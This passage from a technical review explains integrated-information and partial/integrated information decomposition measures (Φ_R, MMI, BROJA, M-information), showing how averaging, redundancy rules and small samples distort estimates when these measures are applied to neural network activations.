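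These accuracy figures do not apply to studies that compute a single Fiedler vector and never compare candidates. Pigozzi and Levin do this, and so does Pae (2026) in *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence in Active Inference Agents*. Both weight each connection by the mutual information between one unit's current value and another's next value. Pae sets statistically insignificant weights to zero, which can break the graph into disconnected pieces and make the second-smallest eigenvalue zero as well. Pigozzi and Levin define the Fiedler vector by the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which in a broken graph would split one of the pieces instead of separating them. When a split fails, Pae's software divides the units by their position in the latent vector, which is arbitrary for most latent dimensions.

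The choice of weight matters too. Toker and Sommer's weight is ((r + 1)/2)^β, where r is the correlation and β here sets how sharply the weight falls as r decreases. Two units that are exact opposites (r = −1) get a weight of zero, less than two independent units. Mutual information ignores the sign of a correlation, so it is better for artificial networks, where signs are often arbitrary. However, no graph of pairwise links can represent an exclusive-or, because every pair of its variables is independent.

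### Divisions that need no search

Arsiwalla and Verschure treat every unit as its own part. There is only one such division and it needs no normalisation, and they applied it to a 998-node model of the human cortex. But for their measure, a time-reversed form of stochastic interaction, this division gives the largest score of any. They see this as an advantage, because the score then captures all the information that the network integrates. However, a network can also score above zero without being a single system. For example, the two unconnected copies at the start of this section would score 0.42 nats.

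An analyst can also divide a network along a boundary in its architecture. Pae's agent has a fast latent vector for immediate perception and a slow one that accumulates history, and one of Pae's analyses puts each in its own part. This division stays the same across training checkpoints, so it cannot cause changes in the score. However, the score measures only how much the two components integrate and does not show whether the network has a weaker link elsewhere. Without normalisation, the score across any fixed division is an upper bound on the minimum over possible divisions.

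### Averaging each half can erase the signal

After dividing the units, Pigozzi and Levin average the activations in each half and analyse only the two averages, as does Pae. This reduces any network to two series of numbers, which makes the remaining calculations easy. Pigozzi and Levin compare the method to slicing a watermelon and asking how well the average number of seeds in one half predicts the average in the other. Unlike seed counts, however, activations can be negative, so positive and negative values can cancel out in the average.

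If two units always have opposite values, their average is always zero, even if each unit's value helps predict the future. A division based on mutual information makes this cancellation more likely, because it treats opposite units as strongly linked and tends to put them in the same half.

The average also depends on signs that have no effect on what the network does. Many hidden units use the tanh function, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Reversing the signs of such a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights reverses the sign of its activation but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The state of a GRU, which Pae's slow latent vector uses, has the same symmetry if its recurrent weights change sign accordingly.

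In the two-unit network from the previous section, only the sum of the units carries information about the future. If both units are in the same half, their average carries 0.51 nats of information about its own next value. Reversing one unit's sign along with its weights turns the average into half the difference between the original activations, which is pure noise. If that noise is unrelated to the other half of the system, every time-based integration measure computed from the two averages is zero.

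Two training runs with different random starting weights can easily learn the same function but give some units opposite signs, which is a serious problem for comparisons between runs. To test a score for this problem, researchers can reverse the signs of randomly chosen units before averaging and recompute the score. If the score changes much, it depends on the units' signs, which are arbitrary.

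### Alternatives to averaging

The most faithful alternative is to keep every unit and use the covariance matrices of the two halves, as the Gaussian formulas allow. Reversing signs, or making any other invertible linear change within a half, then does not affect the score. This method needs more data, because for 64 units the joint covariance matrix of the earlier and later states has 8,256 distinct entries, compared with 10 when each half is reduced to its average.

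As a compromise, analysts can replace each half with its first few principal components. These handle opposite units correctly, and reversing a unit's sign changes at most the sign of a component, which doesn't affect the score. However, the components with the most variance may not carry the most information about the future. If the noise correlation in the two-unit network is −0.9, the difference between the units has a variance of 1.9 and their sum, scaled in the same way, has a variance of 0.28. The first component is then the difference, and keeping only that component loses all 0.51 nats of information. Analysts should therefore check whether the score changes as they keep more components.

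### Checking the division

Kitazono and colleagues recommend first testing a shortcut on small random subsets of the units, where exhaustive search is possible. A subset of 14 units, for example, has only 8,191 divisions. Failure on these subsets is a good reason to choose another method. If the shortcut does well, the next step is to compare it with random search on larger subsets, though it may still fail on the full network.

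The analyst can score a thousand random divisions of the full network, with parts of the same sizes as those in the chosen division. If many of them score as low as the chosen one, either the search failed to find the lowest-scoring division or no division scores clearly lower than the rest.

To test stability, the analyst can resample whole runs, repeat the search, and compare the resulting divisions. Pae lists an audit of this kind as ongoing work. The Rand index can overstate agreement here. Two random divisions into equal halves score about 0.5, and two cuts that isolate different single units out of 64 score 0.94. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance agreement, is safer. Papers should report it with the sizes of the parts and the range of scores across resamples.

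Studies that compare checkpoints should score each one twice, once using a division found by a new search for that checkpoint and once using the same division for all checkpoints. If a trend appears only with the new searches, it may come from changes in the selected division.

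## Separating synergy from redundancy

Even after the network is divided into two parts, a single score across the division mixes redundancy with synergy. In the two-unit network, whole-minus-sum Φ was negative because redundancy outweighed synergy, but the amount of each could not be recovered from the score. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, measures the two separately. An extension called integrated information decomposition (ΦID) does the same for the information that two parts carry about their joint future.

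### Three equations and four unknowns

Let A and B be two sources of information about a target, T. PID splits what they carry into redundancy (Red), information unique to each source (Un) and synergy (Syn):

I(A;T) = Red + Un_A

I(B;T) = Red + Un_B

I(A,B;T) = Red + Un_A + Un_B + Syn

The three totals on the left cannot fix the four unknowns on the right, which PID calls atoms. Starting from any solution, an analyst can add 0.1 nats to both redundancy and synergy, take 0.1 nats from each unique amount, and still satisfy all three equations. Only the difference is settled:

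Red − Syn = I(A;T) + I(B;T) − I(A,B;T)

The usual requirement that no atom be negative narrows the choice, and *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) describes the solutions that remain. Redundancy must be at least the difference above (or zero, if that difference is negative) and at most the smaller of I(A;T) and I(B;T). For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the inputs are fair and independent, each carries 0.311 bits about the output and together they carry 0.811 bits. The redundancy could then be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, and the synergy from 0.189 to 0.5 bits.

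An analyst who wants one number therefore has to add a rule. The usual one for Gaussian data is the MMI rule, already used above for ψ and Φ_R, which takes the top of the range:

Red = min[I(A;T), I(B;T)]

MMI gives the largest redundancy and the largest synergy that any non-negative decomposition allows. It is popular because it needs only the three mutual informations. It also has some theoretical support. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* notes that several other rules agree with it when the variables are Gaussian and the target is a single number. That agreement does not extend to targets with several dimensions, such as the next state of a two-part system, which has at least two.

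### From four atoms to sixteen

An analyst could apply PID to a network by treating the parts' earlier states as sources and the whole network's next state as the target. This would show which part the information came from, but not which part it went to. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) uses ΦID to track both.

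As before, X₁ and X₂ are the earlier states of the two parts, and Y₁ and Y₂ are their later states. Information can be redundant, unique to part 1, unique to part 2 or synergistic in the earlier states, and it can be any of these four in the later states, which makes sixteen atoms. Un₁→Un₂, for example, is information that was only in part 1 and is now only in part 2. Syn→Syn is information that was available only from the two parts together and still is.

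The calculation starts with nine equations, one for the mutual information between each past (X₁, X₂ or both) and each future (Y₁, Y₂ or both). A PID rule adds six more, three for the redundancy between X₁ and X₂ about each future and three for the redundancy between Y₁ and Y₂ about each past. That makes fifteen equations for sixteen atoms. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) shows that adding a value for Red→Red determines all the atoms.

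With MMI, one formula covers all of this. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026), in *DIPHINE*, write it as

I∩(α→β) = min I(a;b), over all a in α and all b in β

Here α is a set of options for the past, which can be "either part alone", "part 1", "part 2" or "both parts together". β is the corresponding set for the future. For example, if α is "either part alone" and β is "both parts together", the formula takes the smaller of I(X₁;Y₁,Y₂) and I(X₂;Y₁,Y₂).

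The results fill a four-by-four table. Mathematicians call this structure a lattice, because the entries have an order in which higher ones include everything in the ones below. I(X₁;Y₁), for example, contains Red→Red, Red→Un₁, Un₁→Red and Un₁→Un₁. A procedure called Möbius inversion removes these overlaps. For this table, it amounts to solving the PID equations twice. In each row, with entries f(either), f(1), f(2) and f(both), the analyst calculates

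Red = f(either)

Un₁ = f(1) − f(either)

Un₂ = f(2) − f(either)

Syn = f(both) − f(1) − f(2) + f(either)

and then does the same to each column of the result.

In the two-unit network with uncorrelated noise, each unit's past carries 0.212 nats about either unit's next value and 0.318 nats about both next values together. The joint past carries 0.318 nats about either next value and 0.511 nats about both together. The inversion leaves four non-zero atoms, with Red→Red at 0.212 nats, Red→Syn and Syn→Red at 0.106 each, and Syn→Syn at 0.087.

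The atoms also explain some odd behaviour of older measures. Transfer entropy from unit 1 to unit 2 is the sum of Syn→Red, Syn→Un₂, Un₁→Red and Un₁→Un₂. Only the last is information that moved from one unit to the other. In the two-unit network, the transfer entropy in each direction consists entirely of Syn→Red. Causal density adds the two transfer entropies, so it counts the same atom twice.

Two measures can also be correlated because they include the same atom. Mediano and colleagues analysed 1,053 sets of time series from biological, physical, social and artificial systems. Transfer entropy had an average correlation of 0.17 with how well each variable predicted its own future. When they controlled for Un₁→Red, an atom included in both quantities, the average fell to −0.001.

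### Why Φ_R removes the negative values

The time-delayed mutual information of the whole system is the sum of all sixteen atoms. Each part's own time-delayed mutual information contains four of them, and Red→Red is in both sets of four. Subtracting the parts from the whole therefore removes Red→Red twice, although the whole contains it only once:

Φ = Syn→Red + Syn→Un₁ + Syn→Un₂ + Syn→Syn + Red→Syn + Un₁→Syn + Un₂→Syn + Un₁→Un₂ + Un₂→Un₁ − Red→Red

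Φ_R adds Red→Red back, leaving the nine positive terms. In the two-unit network, these sum to 0.298 nats, and subtracting the 0.212 nats of Red→Red gives the whole-minus-sum score of 0.086 nats. When the noise correlation rises to 0.9, Red→Red grows from 42% to 94% of the total, which makes the score negative.

With MMI, Φ_R has a simple formula:

Φ_R = I(X;Y) − I(X₁;Y₁) − I(X₂;Y₂) + min I(Xᵢ;Yⱼ)

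The minimum is over all four pairings of an earlier part with a later one. Φ_R cannot be negative. By the chain rule for mutual information, I(X;Y) is at least I(X₁;Y₁) + I(X₂;Y₂) − I(X₁;Y₂), and the same is true with I(X₂;Y₁) as the last term. Whole-minus-sum Φ can therefore fall below zero by no more than the smaller of these two cross terms. If the minimum is a cross term, adding it brings the total to at least zero. If the minimum is one part's information about its own future, adding it cancels that part's term and leaves the whole's information minus the other part's, which cannot be negative.

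The correction can reverse a conclusion. Mediano and colleagues simulated human brain activity while varying the strength of connections between regions. Whole-minus-sum Φ became sharply negative, while Φ_R peaked, around the strength at which earlier studies found that the model best fits recordings from awake people.

Φ_R still mixes different processes. Mediano and colleagues describe three pairs of binary units that each have a whole-minus-sum Φ of 1 bit and no redundancy. In the first, one unit copies the other's previous value, so the whole bit is in Un₁→Un₂. In the second, one unit becomes the exclusive-or of both units' previous values, so the whole bit is in Syn→Un₁. In the third, both units take random values, except that the number of ones stays odd or stays even, so the whole bit is in Syn→Syn. Φ_R is also 1 bit for each pair, so only the separate atoms can distinguish them.

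### Where MMI finds synergy that isn't there

How well the atoms separate synergy from redundancy depends on the redundancy rule. Suppose the target consists of two independent numbers, M₁ and M₂. Source A carries 1 nat of information about M₁ only, and source B carries 1 nat about M₂ only. In a Gaussian version, M₁ and M₂ each have variance 1, and each source is its own number plus independent noise with variance 0.157.

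The sources have nothing in common, and neither helps to interpret the other, so the natural answer is 1 nat of unique information in each. But MMI sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts the two sources carry, even if the information is different. Each source carries 1 nat, so redundancy is 1 nat. The equations then give zero unique information for both sources and 2 − 1 = 1 nat of synergy.

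Researchers have known about this defect for years. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026), which uses MMI, lists the defect as a known limitation. In *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023) built larger systems from simple Gaussian ones whose correct decompositions were known, and found that MMI decomposed the larger systems incorrectly.

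### Two independent units and the Syn→Syn atom

The same error has larger effects in ΦID. Suppose two units never interact. Unit 1 carries a₁ nats about its own future, unit 2 carries a₂ nats about its own, and neither carries any about the other's. Let m be the smaller of a₁ and a₂. The MMI formula gives this table, with the past in the rows and the future in the columns:

| | Either unit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Both |
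|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | m |
| Unit 1 | 0 | a₁ | 0 | a₁ |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | a₂ | a₂ |
| Both | m | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ + a₂ |

The m in the top right corner comes from the earlier mistake. Each unit carries information about a different half of the joint future, but MMI counts the smaller amount as common to both. The m in the bottom left corner comes from the same mistake with past and future swapped.

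Solving the PID equations along each row changes the "Both" row to m, a₁ − m, a₂ − m and m. It also leaves m at the end of the top row and zeros at the end of the middle two. Solving down the columns then gives the atoms:

| | Red | Un₁ | Un₂ | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 | 0 | m |
| Un₁ | 0 | a₁ | 0 | −m |
| Un₂ | 0 | 0 | a₂ | −m |
| Syn | m | −m | −m | 2m |

The correct table would contain only a₁ and a₂. MMI adds a Syn→Syn atom of 2m, two other positive atoms of m and four negative atoms of −m. These spurious atoms add up to zero, so the total is still a₁ + a₂ and does not reveal the error. They also cancel within Φ_R, which is correctly zero because the Syn row adds up to m, the other three atoms in the Syn column add up to −m, and no information moves between the units.

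If the units are equally predictable, 2m is the entire time-delayed mutual information. In the independent pair described earlier, where each unit has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value, the Syn→Syn atom accounts for all 1.66 nats. Anyone who looked only at this atom would conclude that all the system's information was in the combination of its units, when none of it was.

Varley (2024), in *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information*, found the same kind of failure in the sum of the four atoms that start from synergy, which equals integrated synergy ψ under MMI. Varley compared two binary units that each flip at every step, independently of each other, with two units that keep only their joint parity. The sum is 1 bit in both systems, although only the parity system combines information. The Syn→Syn atom is more misleading, at 2 bits for the independent units and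 1 bit for the parity system.

Synergy can even increase when a system's units become independent, as Varley also showed. When two independent units that each carry the same 0.212 nats about their own next value replace the two-unit network, Φ_R falls from 0.298 nats to zero, as it should. But Syn→Syn rises from 0.087 to 0.425 nats, and the total of the four atoms rises from 0.193 to 0.212. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) reports a similar contrast for two particles that move randomly while attracting each other. MMI synergy fell as the coupling became stronger, whereas whole-minus-sum Φ and Φ_R tracked the coupling at short timescales. The paper interprets MMI synergy as measuring complementarity between variables more than interaction.

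A high Syn→Syn atom alone is therefore not evidence of integration, because it can arise simply when both units' activations change slowly, as they often do in neural networks. If one layer's units change more slowly than another's, ranking the layers by this atom may only rank them by how slowly their units change. An analyst who reports the atom should also report Φ_R, the negative atoms, and each unit's information about its own future. A simple check is to compare the atom with twice the smaller of the two units' values for that information. If the two quantities are close and Φ_R is near zero, the apparent synergy is probably information that each unit stores separately.

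### Other redundancy rules

The best-known alternative is BROJA, named after its five authors' initials. It considers every joint distribution that preserves each source's relationship with the target, and finds the one in which the two sources together carry the least information about the target. Synergy is the amount by which the information in the real system exceeds that minimum. In the example with M₁ and M₂, the minimum is 2 nats, so both synergy and redundancy are zero.

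Venkatesh and colleagues compute BROJA for Gaussian data by searching only Gaussian distributions. This restriction could overestimate unique information, and so underestimate redundancy and synergy, but they conjecture that the result is exact. Their method is also additive, meaning that the atoms of two independent systems add up to the atoms of the combined system. MMI lacks this property, which is why it fails when the target has several independent components.

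Van Santen and colleagues study a method called Hi-Fi, which is at the opposite extreme from MMI. Hi-Fi gives the smallest redundancy and synergy that any non-negative decomposition allows, so at least one of the two is always zero. For the AND gate, redundancy is 0 bits under Hi-Fi, 0.082 under a rule called I_dep, and 0.311 under both BROJA and MMI.

The choice of rule also matters for the two-unit network. Each unit carries 0.318 nats about the joint next state, and the pair carries 0.511. Redundancy must therefore lie between 0.125 and 0.318 nats, and synergy between 0 and 0.193. MMI and BROJA both give the highest values in these ranges. They agree because only the sum of the next values depends on the past, so the target is effectively a single number. Hi-Fi gives zero synergy. The three mutual informations are enough to calculate such ranges, and if the synergy range starts at zero,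 whether there is any synergy depends on the rule.

Other rules, such as common change in surprisal (CCS), allow negative atoms. CCS considers each outcome separately and counts redundancy where both sources make the outcome more expected or both make it less expected. Mediano and colleagues calculated Φ_R with both CCS and MMI for their 1,053 datasets and found a rank correlation of 0.95. This is good evidence that Φ_R does not depend much on the rule, but it shows little about Syn→Syn, because calculating Φ_R requires the rule only for Red→Red, while calculating Syn→Syn requires it for several entries of the table.

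In *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026) avoid MMI by defining synergy as a distance. For two sources, they build one model in which the target depends only on the first source and another in which it depends only on the second. They blend the two models to match the real distribution as closely as possible, and define synergy as the Kullback–Leibler divergence that remains between the blend and the real distribution. For two past and two future variables, they calculate separate synergies for groups of three variables and for all four, then use ΦID to work out how these synergies overlap.

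### Which properties can hold together

No rule is generally accepted, partly because some of the properties researchers want contradict one another. The 2026 review checks 19 rules against 20 properties and collects the known proofs of incompatibility.

Nearly every rule for measuring redundancy satisfies three basic properties: a single source's redundancy is its mutual information with the target, the order of the sources does not matter, and adding a source never increases redundancy. The review proves that no rule with all three can also satisfy a chain rule for targets, which would let analysts add up redundancy about one part of a target and then the next, as they can with mutual information. With two sources, the chain rule is the only property analysts have to give up, and the other 19 are compatible as far as anyone knows.

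With three or more sources, there is a further conflict between keeping every atom nonnegative and a property called independent identity, which requires independent sources to have no redundancy about a target that copies them. Let two sources be fair, independent coins, let the third be their exclusive-or, and let the target be a copy of all three. Any two of the sources are independent, so under this property no two should overlap. Each carries 1 bit about the target, which makes 3 bits without overlap. But the target has only 2 bits of entropy, since any two sources determine the third, so at least one atom has to be negative.

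A rule for three or more sources can therefore keep all atoms non-negative only if it violates independent identity or its results depend on how the target is labelled. (Labelling matters because the argument treats a copy of three coins as equivalent to a copy of two.) MMI keeps all atoms non-negative for any number of sources but violates independent identity, as the M₁ and M₂ example shows. Non-negativity is guaranteed only for PID with a single target, so MMI can still give negative atoms in ΦID.

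Some researchers reject independent identity, arguing that two independent sources can still rule out the same possible outcomes and so share information in a meaningful sense. This definition of redundancy is coherent, but it weakens both the link between redundancy and overlap between the sources and the link between synergy and interaction.

BROJA satisfies 16 of the 20 properties, more than any other rule, but it gives a full decomposition only for two sources. No existing rule satisfies the largest combinations of properties that the known proofs allow. The review suggests that this may be because researchers have not yet discovered all the incompatibilities between properties.

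### The number of atoms and the limits of pairs

With more than two sources, PID needs an atom for every distinct way of sharing information, such as information available either from source 1 alone or from sources 2 and 3 together. There are 4 atoms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and 7,828,352 for six. *The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) describes how ΦID pairs every atom for the past with every atom for the future. This squares the number of atoms, giving 324 for three units and about 61 trillion for six. Faster algorithms for the inversion help only up to a point, because there are still too many atoms to list, let alone interpret.

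Most studies of large networks therefore calculate ΦID for every pair of units and average the results. For 64 units, this means 2,016 decompositions, each with only sixteen atoms. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* points out that such averages, including those in the work on a synergistic core in language models, measure synergy only between two units at a time.

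Analyzing units in pairs can miss a relationship among three or more. Suppose three binary units take random values at each step, except that the number of ones always stays odd or always stays even. Knowing all three values narrows the next state from eight possibilities to four, so the time-delayed mutual information is 1 bit. If one unit is left out, its value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the other two give no information about the parity, and their next values are equally likely to be any of the four combinations. All nine mutual informations for that pair are therefore zero, and so are all sixteen atoms. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the average synergy is zero, although the three units together carry 1 bit that no smaller group carries.

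Analyzing triplets of units would reveal this relationship but would miss a parity rule across four units. A low pairwise average can rule out strong synergy between pairs but not synergy in larger groups.

### What a covariance matrix can and cannot show

Gaussian formulas have another limit, which adding units to each group doesn't remove. Covariances can still reveal synergy, as in the earlier example of the adding unit, and that synergy can be strong. Suppose a target T has variance 1, source B is independent noise with variance 99, and source A is T plus B plus extra noise with variance 0.157. B alone carries no information about T, and A alone carries only 0.005 nats because B varies so much more than T. Subtracting B from A removes most of the noise, so the two sources together carry 1 nat, of which 0.995 nats is synergy. Since B alone carries no information about T, every non-negative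 PID gives this value.

*Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) shows that two uncorrelated Gaussian sources can have arbitrarily large net synergy about a target. Venkatesh and colleagues note that Gaussian variables can only approach pure synergy, in which neither source alone has any information about the target.

All of this synergy follows from pairwise correlations. A Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariances, so it contains no dependence beyond what those covariances require. In the parity system and the exclusive-or, none of the dependence appears in the covariances. The same is true when a unit in a network multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero. The unit's value is uncorrelated with either input, so every Gaussian atom that links it to them is zero.

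"Higher-order" can therefore mean two things. One is information that is available only from several variables together, which a covariance can reveal. The other is a dependence that no set of pairwise relationships can reproduce, which a covariance cannot reveal. Van Santen and colleagues separate the two for discrete variables. They fit the maximum-entropy model that matches every pairwise distribution, then use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether a three-way term is also needed to explain the data. In a Gaussian model this term is zero by construction, so a Gaussian score cannot show that three units interact in a way that pairs cannot explain.

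### Measures that avoid the full lattice

Besides averaging over small groups, analysts can limit the calculation to a few chosen atoms, use a reduced decomposition whose size grows linearly with the number of sources, or settle for a summary such as O-information.

Another approach calculates total synergy by subtracting the "union" of what the sources carry separately from what they carry together. The union is the BROJA minimum, extended to any number of sources. Griffith uses this synergy to measure integration across a partition, and the result differs from Φ_R when information only moves between parts. If two binary units copy each other's last value, whole-minus-sum Φ and Φ_R are both 2 bits, because all the information crosses the partition. Griffith's measure is zero, because each unit receives only one signal and nothing is combined. Griffith argues that integration requires information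 to be combined somewhere. IIT's 2023 formula, like Φ_R, counts the exchange. The choice between these scores therefore depends on whether the analyst counts transfer as integration.

Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, extend the union to systems with several targets. They search for the distribution with the lowest mutual information between past and future, among all those that preserve the joint distribution of every single earlier unit with every single later unit. The minimum, W, is the information that these pairwise links can explain. What remains is M-information:

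M = I(X;Y) − W

With Gaussian data, the search fixes each unit's variance and every covariance between an earlier and a later unit, and varies the covariances among the earlier units and among the later ones. This problem is provably convex and has a single solution, so an ordinary gradient method can find it. If a non-Gaussian distribution would give a lower minimum, the Gaussian search overestimates W and underestimates M.

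M-information works well in both earlier test cases. For two independent units, W equals a₁ + a₂, so M is zero whatever their self-information, and the spurious synergy of MMI disappears. In the two-unit network with uncorrelated noise, W falls to 0.212 nats, which leaves M at 0.298, the same as Φ_R. When the noise correlation is 0.9, M and Φ_R are both 0.032. The two measures differ when units simply copy each other, because only Φ_R includes the transfer. This is consistent with the paper's own tests, in which M was close to zero for Gaussian systems whose units kept or exchanged their values, and high for a Gaussian analogue of the exclusive-or.

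A single number for the whole system cannot show which units are involved or how many have to act together. The Gaussian version also misses any dependence that does not appear in the covariances. In the three-unit parity system, every earlier unit is independent of every later one, so the exact W is zero, while the exact M is 1 bit. The system's covariance matrix is the same as that of unrelated coins, so the Gaussian estimate of M is zero.

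## Estimating from limited and non-Gaussian data

Most of the examples so far used exact covariances. An analyst has only a sample, and usually makes a plug-in estimate by putting the sample covariance into a formula. This overestimates mutual information, and in a large network the error can be larger than the true value.

### Why plug-in estimates are too high

In a sample of N rows, two independent units will usually have a small positive or negative correlation, typically about 1/√N in size. Mutual information depends on the square of the correlation, so errors in either direction raise the estimate, by about 1/(2N) nats on average. Two blocks of p and q units have pq pairs of units between them, so the plug-in estimate is about pq/(2N) nats when the true value is zero. For two blocks of 64 units and 10,000 samples, this is about 0.2 nats.

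The integration measures also have this bias. If 64 units produce independent noise at every step, the plug-in estimate of their time-delayed mutual information is 0.20 nats for the whole and 0.05 for each half. The estimated whole-minus-sum Φ is then 0.10 nats and the estimated stochastic interaction is 0.15, although no unit affects any other.

Averaging scores over runs doesn't help, because the error has the same sign in every run. The 0.2-nat error varies by only about 0.005 nats from one sample to the next, so averaging twenty runs would give a narrow error bar around the wrong value. Pooling the rows of all twenty runs before computing the score lowers the bias to 0.01 nats, although pooling causes other problems when the runs differ in topic. Unequal sample sizes also distort comparisons. A checkpoint with 10,000 samples will seem to have 0.1 nats more mutual information than an identical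 one with 20,000.

### Correlated time steps and singular matrices

The formula pq/(2N) assumes that the rows are independent. Successive activations usually resemble each other, so 10,000 consecutive steps contain less evidence about the covariances than 10,000 independent ones. If two unrelated units each have a correlation of a with their own next value, the expected squared error in their estimated correlation grows by a factor of (1 + a²)/(1 − a²), which is 9.5 for a = 0.9. Two blocks of 64 such units would seem to share about 2 nats of information after 10,000 steps, even if neither block affects the other.

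The calculation fails when the table has too few rows. After the analyst subtracts the mean, N rows vary in at most N − 1 independent directions. If the table has N or more columns, the sample covariance is therefore singular, so its determinant is zero and its log-determinant is minus infinity. Time-delayed measures need two columns per unit, one for its earlier value and one for its later value. The 4,096 residual coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B therefore require at least 8,193 rows for the formula to return a finite value.

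An estimate can be too biased to use even with enough samples to invert the covariance matrix. For 64 units at two time steps, 200 samples are enough to invert it, but the bias is about 16 nats. For the Llama coordinates, the bias is about 87 nats with 100,000 samples. Lowering the Llama bias to 0.1 nats would take about 84 million samples, and more if neighbouring tokens are correlated.

### Reducing the bias

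For Gaussian data with independent rows, the bias depends only on the number of samples and the number of units. The true covariances make no difference, so an analyst can calculate the bias and subtract it:

bias = ½ [Σₖ₌₁ᵖ log(1 − k/N) + Σₖ₌₁^q log(1 − k/N) − Σₖ₌₁^(p+q) log(1 − k/N)]

When N is large, this is close to pq/(2N). Venkatesh and colleagues use the same expression, but their printed version omits the factor of ½, so code that follows it will subtract twice the correct amount.

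A shuffled baseline estimates the bias without a formula. The analyst pairs each row of one block with a random row of the other, recomputes the mutual information, repeats this perhaps a hundred times, and subtracts the average from the original estimate. If the rows are correlated in time, ordinary shuffling gives too low a baseline, because it removes the similarity between neighbouring rows that increases the bias. Shifting one block by a large random number of steps preserves that similarity, as does pairing one run's earlier states with another run's later ones.

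When a measure combines several mutual informations, the analyst should correct each one before combining them. Corrected values will sometimes be negative, and setting these to zero would reintroduce an upward bias in the average over thousands of pairs. The MMI rule itself tends to underestimate redundancy when two sources carry equal amounts of information, because it picks whichever estimate sampling error made smaller.

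Shrinkage makes a singular matrix usable. It replaces the sample covariance S with

(1 − λ)S + λD

where D contains only the variances and λ is between 0 and 1. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a popular formula in 2004 for choosing λ from the data, using a multiple of the identity matrix in place of D. Shrinkage reduces spurious correlations, but real ones shrink too. With λ = 0.1, a true correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.72, and the mutual information falls from 0.51 to 0.37 nats. Formulas of this kind minimise the error in the covariance matrix, which is not the same as minimising the error in an integration measure. They also choose a larger λ for smaller samples, so two checkpoints should have the same number of samples and the same λ.

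Dimension reduction is often the most practical remedy. Keeping ten principal components from each block of 64 lowers the bias at 10,000 samples from 0.2 to 0.005 nats. However, the discarded components may carry the information of interest, as in the earlier example where the largest component was pure noise. Venkatesh and colleagues kept the top ten components from each area of the mouse visual cortex and repeated the analysis with twenty.

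### A bias correction for Gaussian PID

Correcting the three mutual informations in a PID doesn't settle the bias of its four atoms, because there are still more unknowns than equations. Venkatesh and colleagues add a rule for the union information, which is everything the sources carry apart from synergy. They assume that its bias is the same fraction of its value as the bias of the joint mutual information:

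corrected union = estimated union × (1 − bias of joint / estimated joint)

For example, suppose the target and each of the two sources have ten dimensions, and there are 500 samples. The bias of the joint mutual information is about 10 × 20/(2 × 500) = 0.2 nats. If the joint estimate is 1.2 nats and the union estimate is 0.9, the corrected values are 1.0 and 0.75, and the synergy falls from 0.3 to 0.25 nats. If the correction would make an atom negative, a final step moves the union to the nearest allowed value.

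They tested this on simulated Gaussian systems with 10 and 20 dimensions per variable, drawing 100 samples for each setting. The corrected atoms were close to the truth in most systems, even for small samples. In the one exception, a system in which both sources carried only unique information, the method removed too much unique information and left some false redundancy and synergy. This is likely because all the estimated synergy in such a system is error, but the rule removes only a fraction of it.

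Venkatesh and colleagues call the correction heuristic because they have no proof that it is unbiased. It also relies on their assumption that the best solution for Gaussian data is itself Gaussian. When they compared two experimental conditions with unequal numbers of trials, they repeated the analysis with equal numbers, and their conclusions held. For bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling rows with replacement, they found the correction more stable when N counted only the distinct rows in each resample.

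Liardi and colleagues applied the same correction to W, the pairwise part of the information in their M-information measure. They generated data from random covariance matrices and compared the estimates with the true values. With 10,000 samples, the error was below 1% for every system size they tried. These samples were Gaussian, so the result is only weak evidence of how accurate the estimates would be for activations with a different distribution.

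### Ranks and the Gaussian copula

Activations often have heavy tails or pile up near a limit. Suppose two standard Gaussian variables have a correlation of 0.8, and the analyst records the exponential of each. The exponential is one-to-one, so the true mutual information is still 0.51 nats. But the correlation of the recorded values is 0.71, and the Gaussian formula gives 0.36 nats.

A rank transform fixes this by giving every unit a Gaussian distribution. The analyst replaces each of a unit's N values with its rank, divides the rank by N + 1, and converts the result to the value at that quantile of a standard normal distribution. The covariance formulas then apply as before. Statisticians call this fitting a Gaussian copula, where a copula is what remains of a joint distribution after removing the shapes of the separate distributions.

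The transform can't change how the units depend on one another. Suppose the first unit is Gaussian and the second equals the first multiplied by +1 or −1 at random. The second unit is then also Gaussian and their correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero before and after the transform. But the units are dependent, because knowing the first value narrows the second down to two possibilities. For total correlation, the Gaussian value after the transform cannot exceed the true one, apart from sampling error. A measure that subtracts one mutual information from another has no such guarantee.

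ReLU neurons often output exactly zero, and these tied values have no natural ranking. Breaking the ties at random adds noise, while giving all the zeros the same rank leaves a spike in the distribution. The transform also treats each unit separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes.

Moderate departures from a Gaussian distribution may have little effect on the estimates. Venkatesh and colleagues applied their Gaussian PID to a small system of Poisson counts, using a million samples, and the atoms closely matched those from an exact calculation. Liardi and colleagues fitted a Gaussian copula to a nonlinear model of two interacting neuron populations and found that M-information was highest where the model oscillates steadily. This result is encouraging, but they had no exact value of M-information to compare their estimates with.

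### Nearest-neighbour estimators

Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The best known is KSG, which Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger published in 2004. For each sample, KSG finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, using both variables. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance in X alone (n_x) and in Y alone (n_y). If X and Y are strongly related, few samples are close in one variable but far apart in the other, so the counts are low. The estimate is

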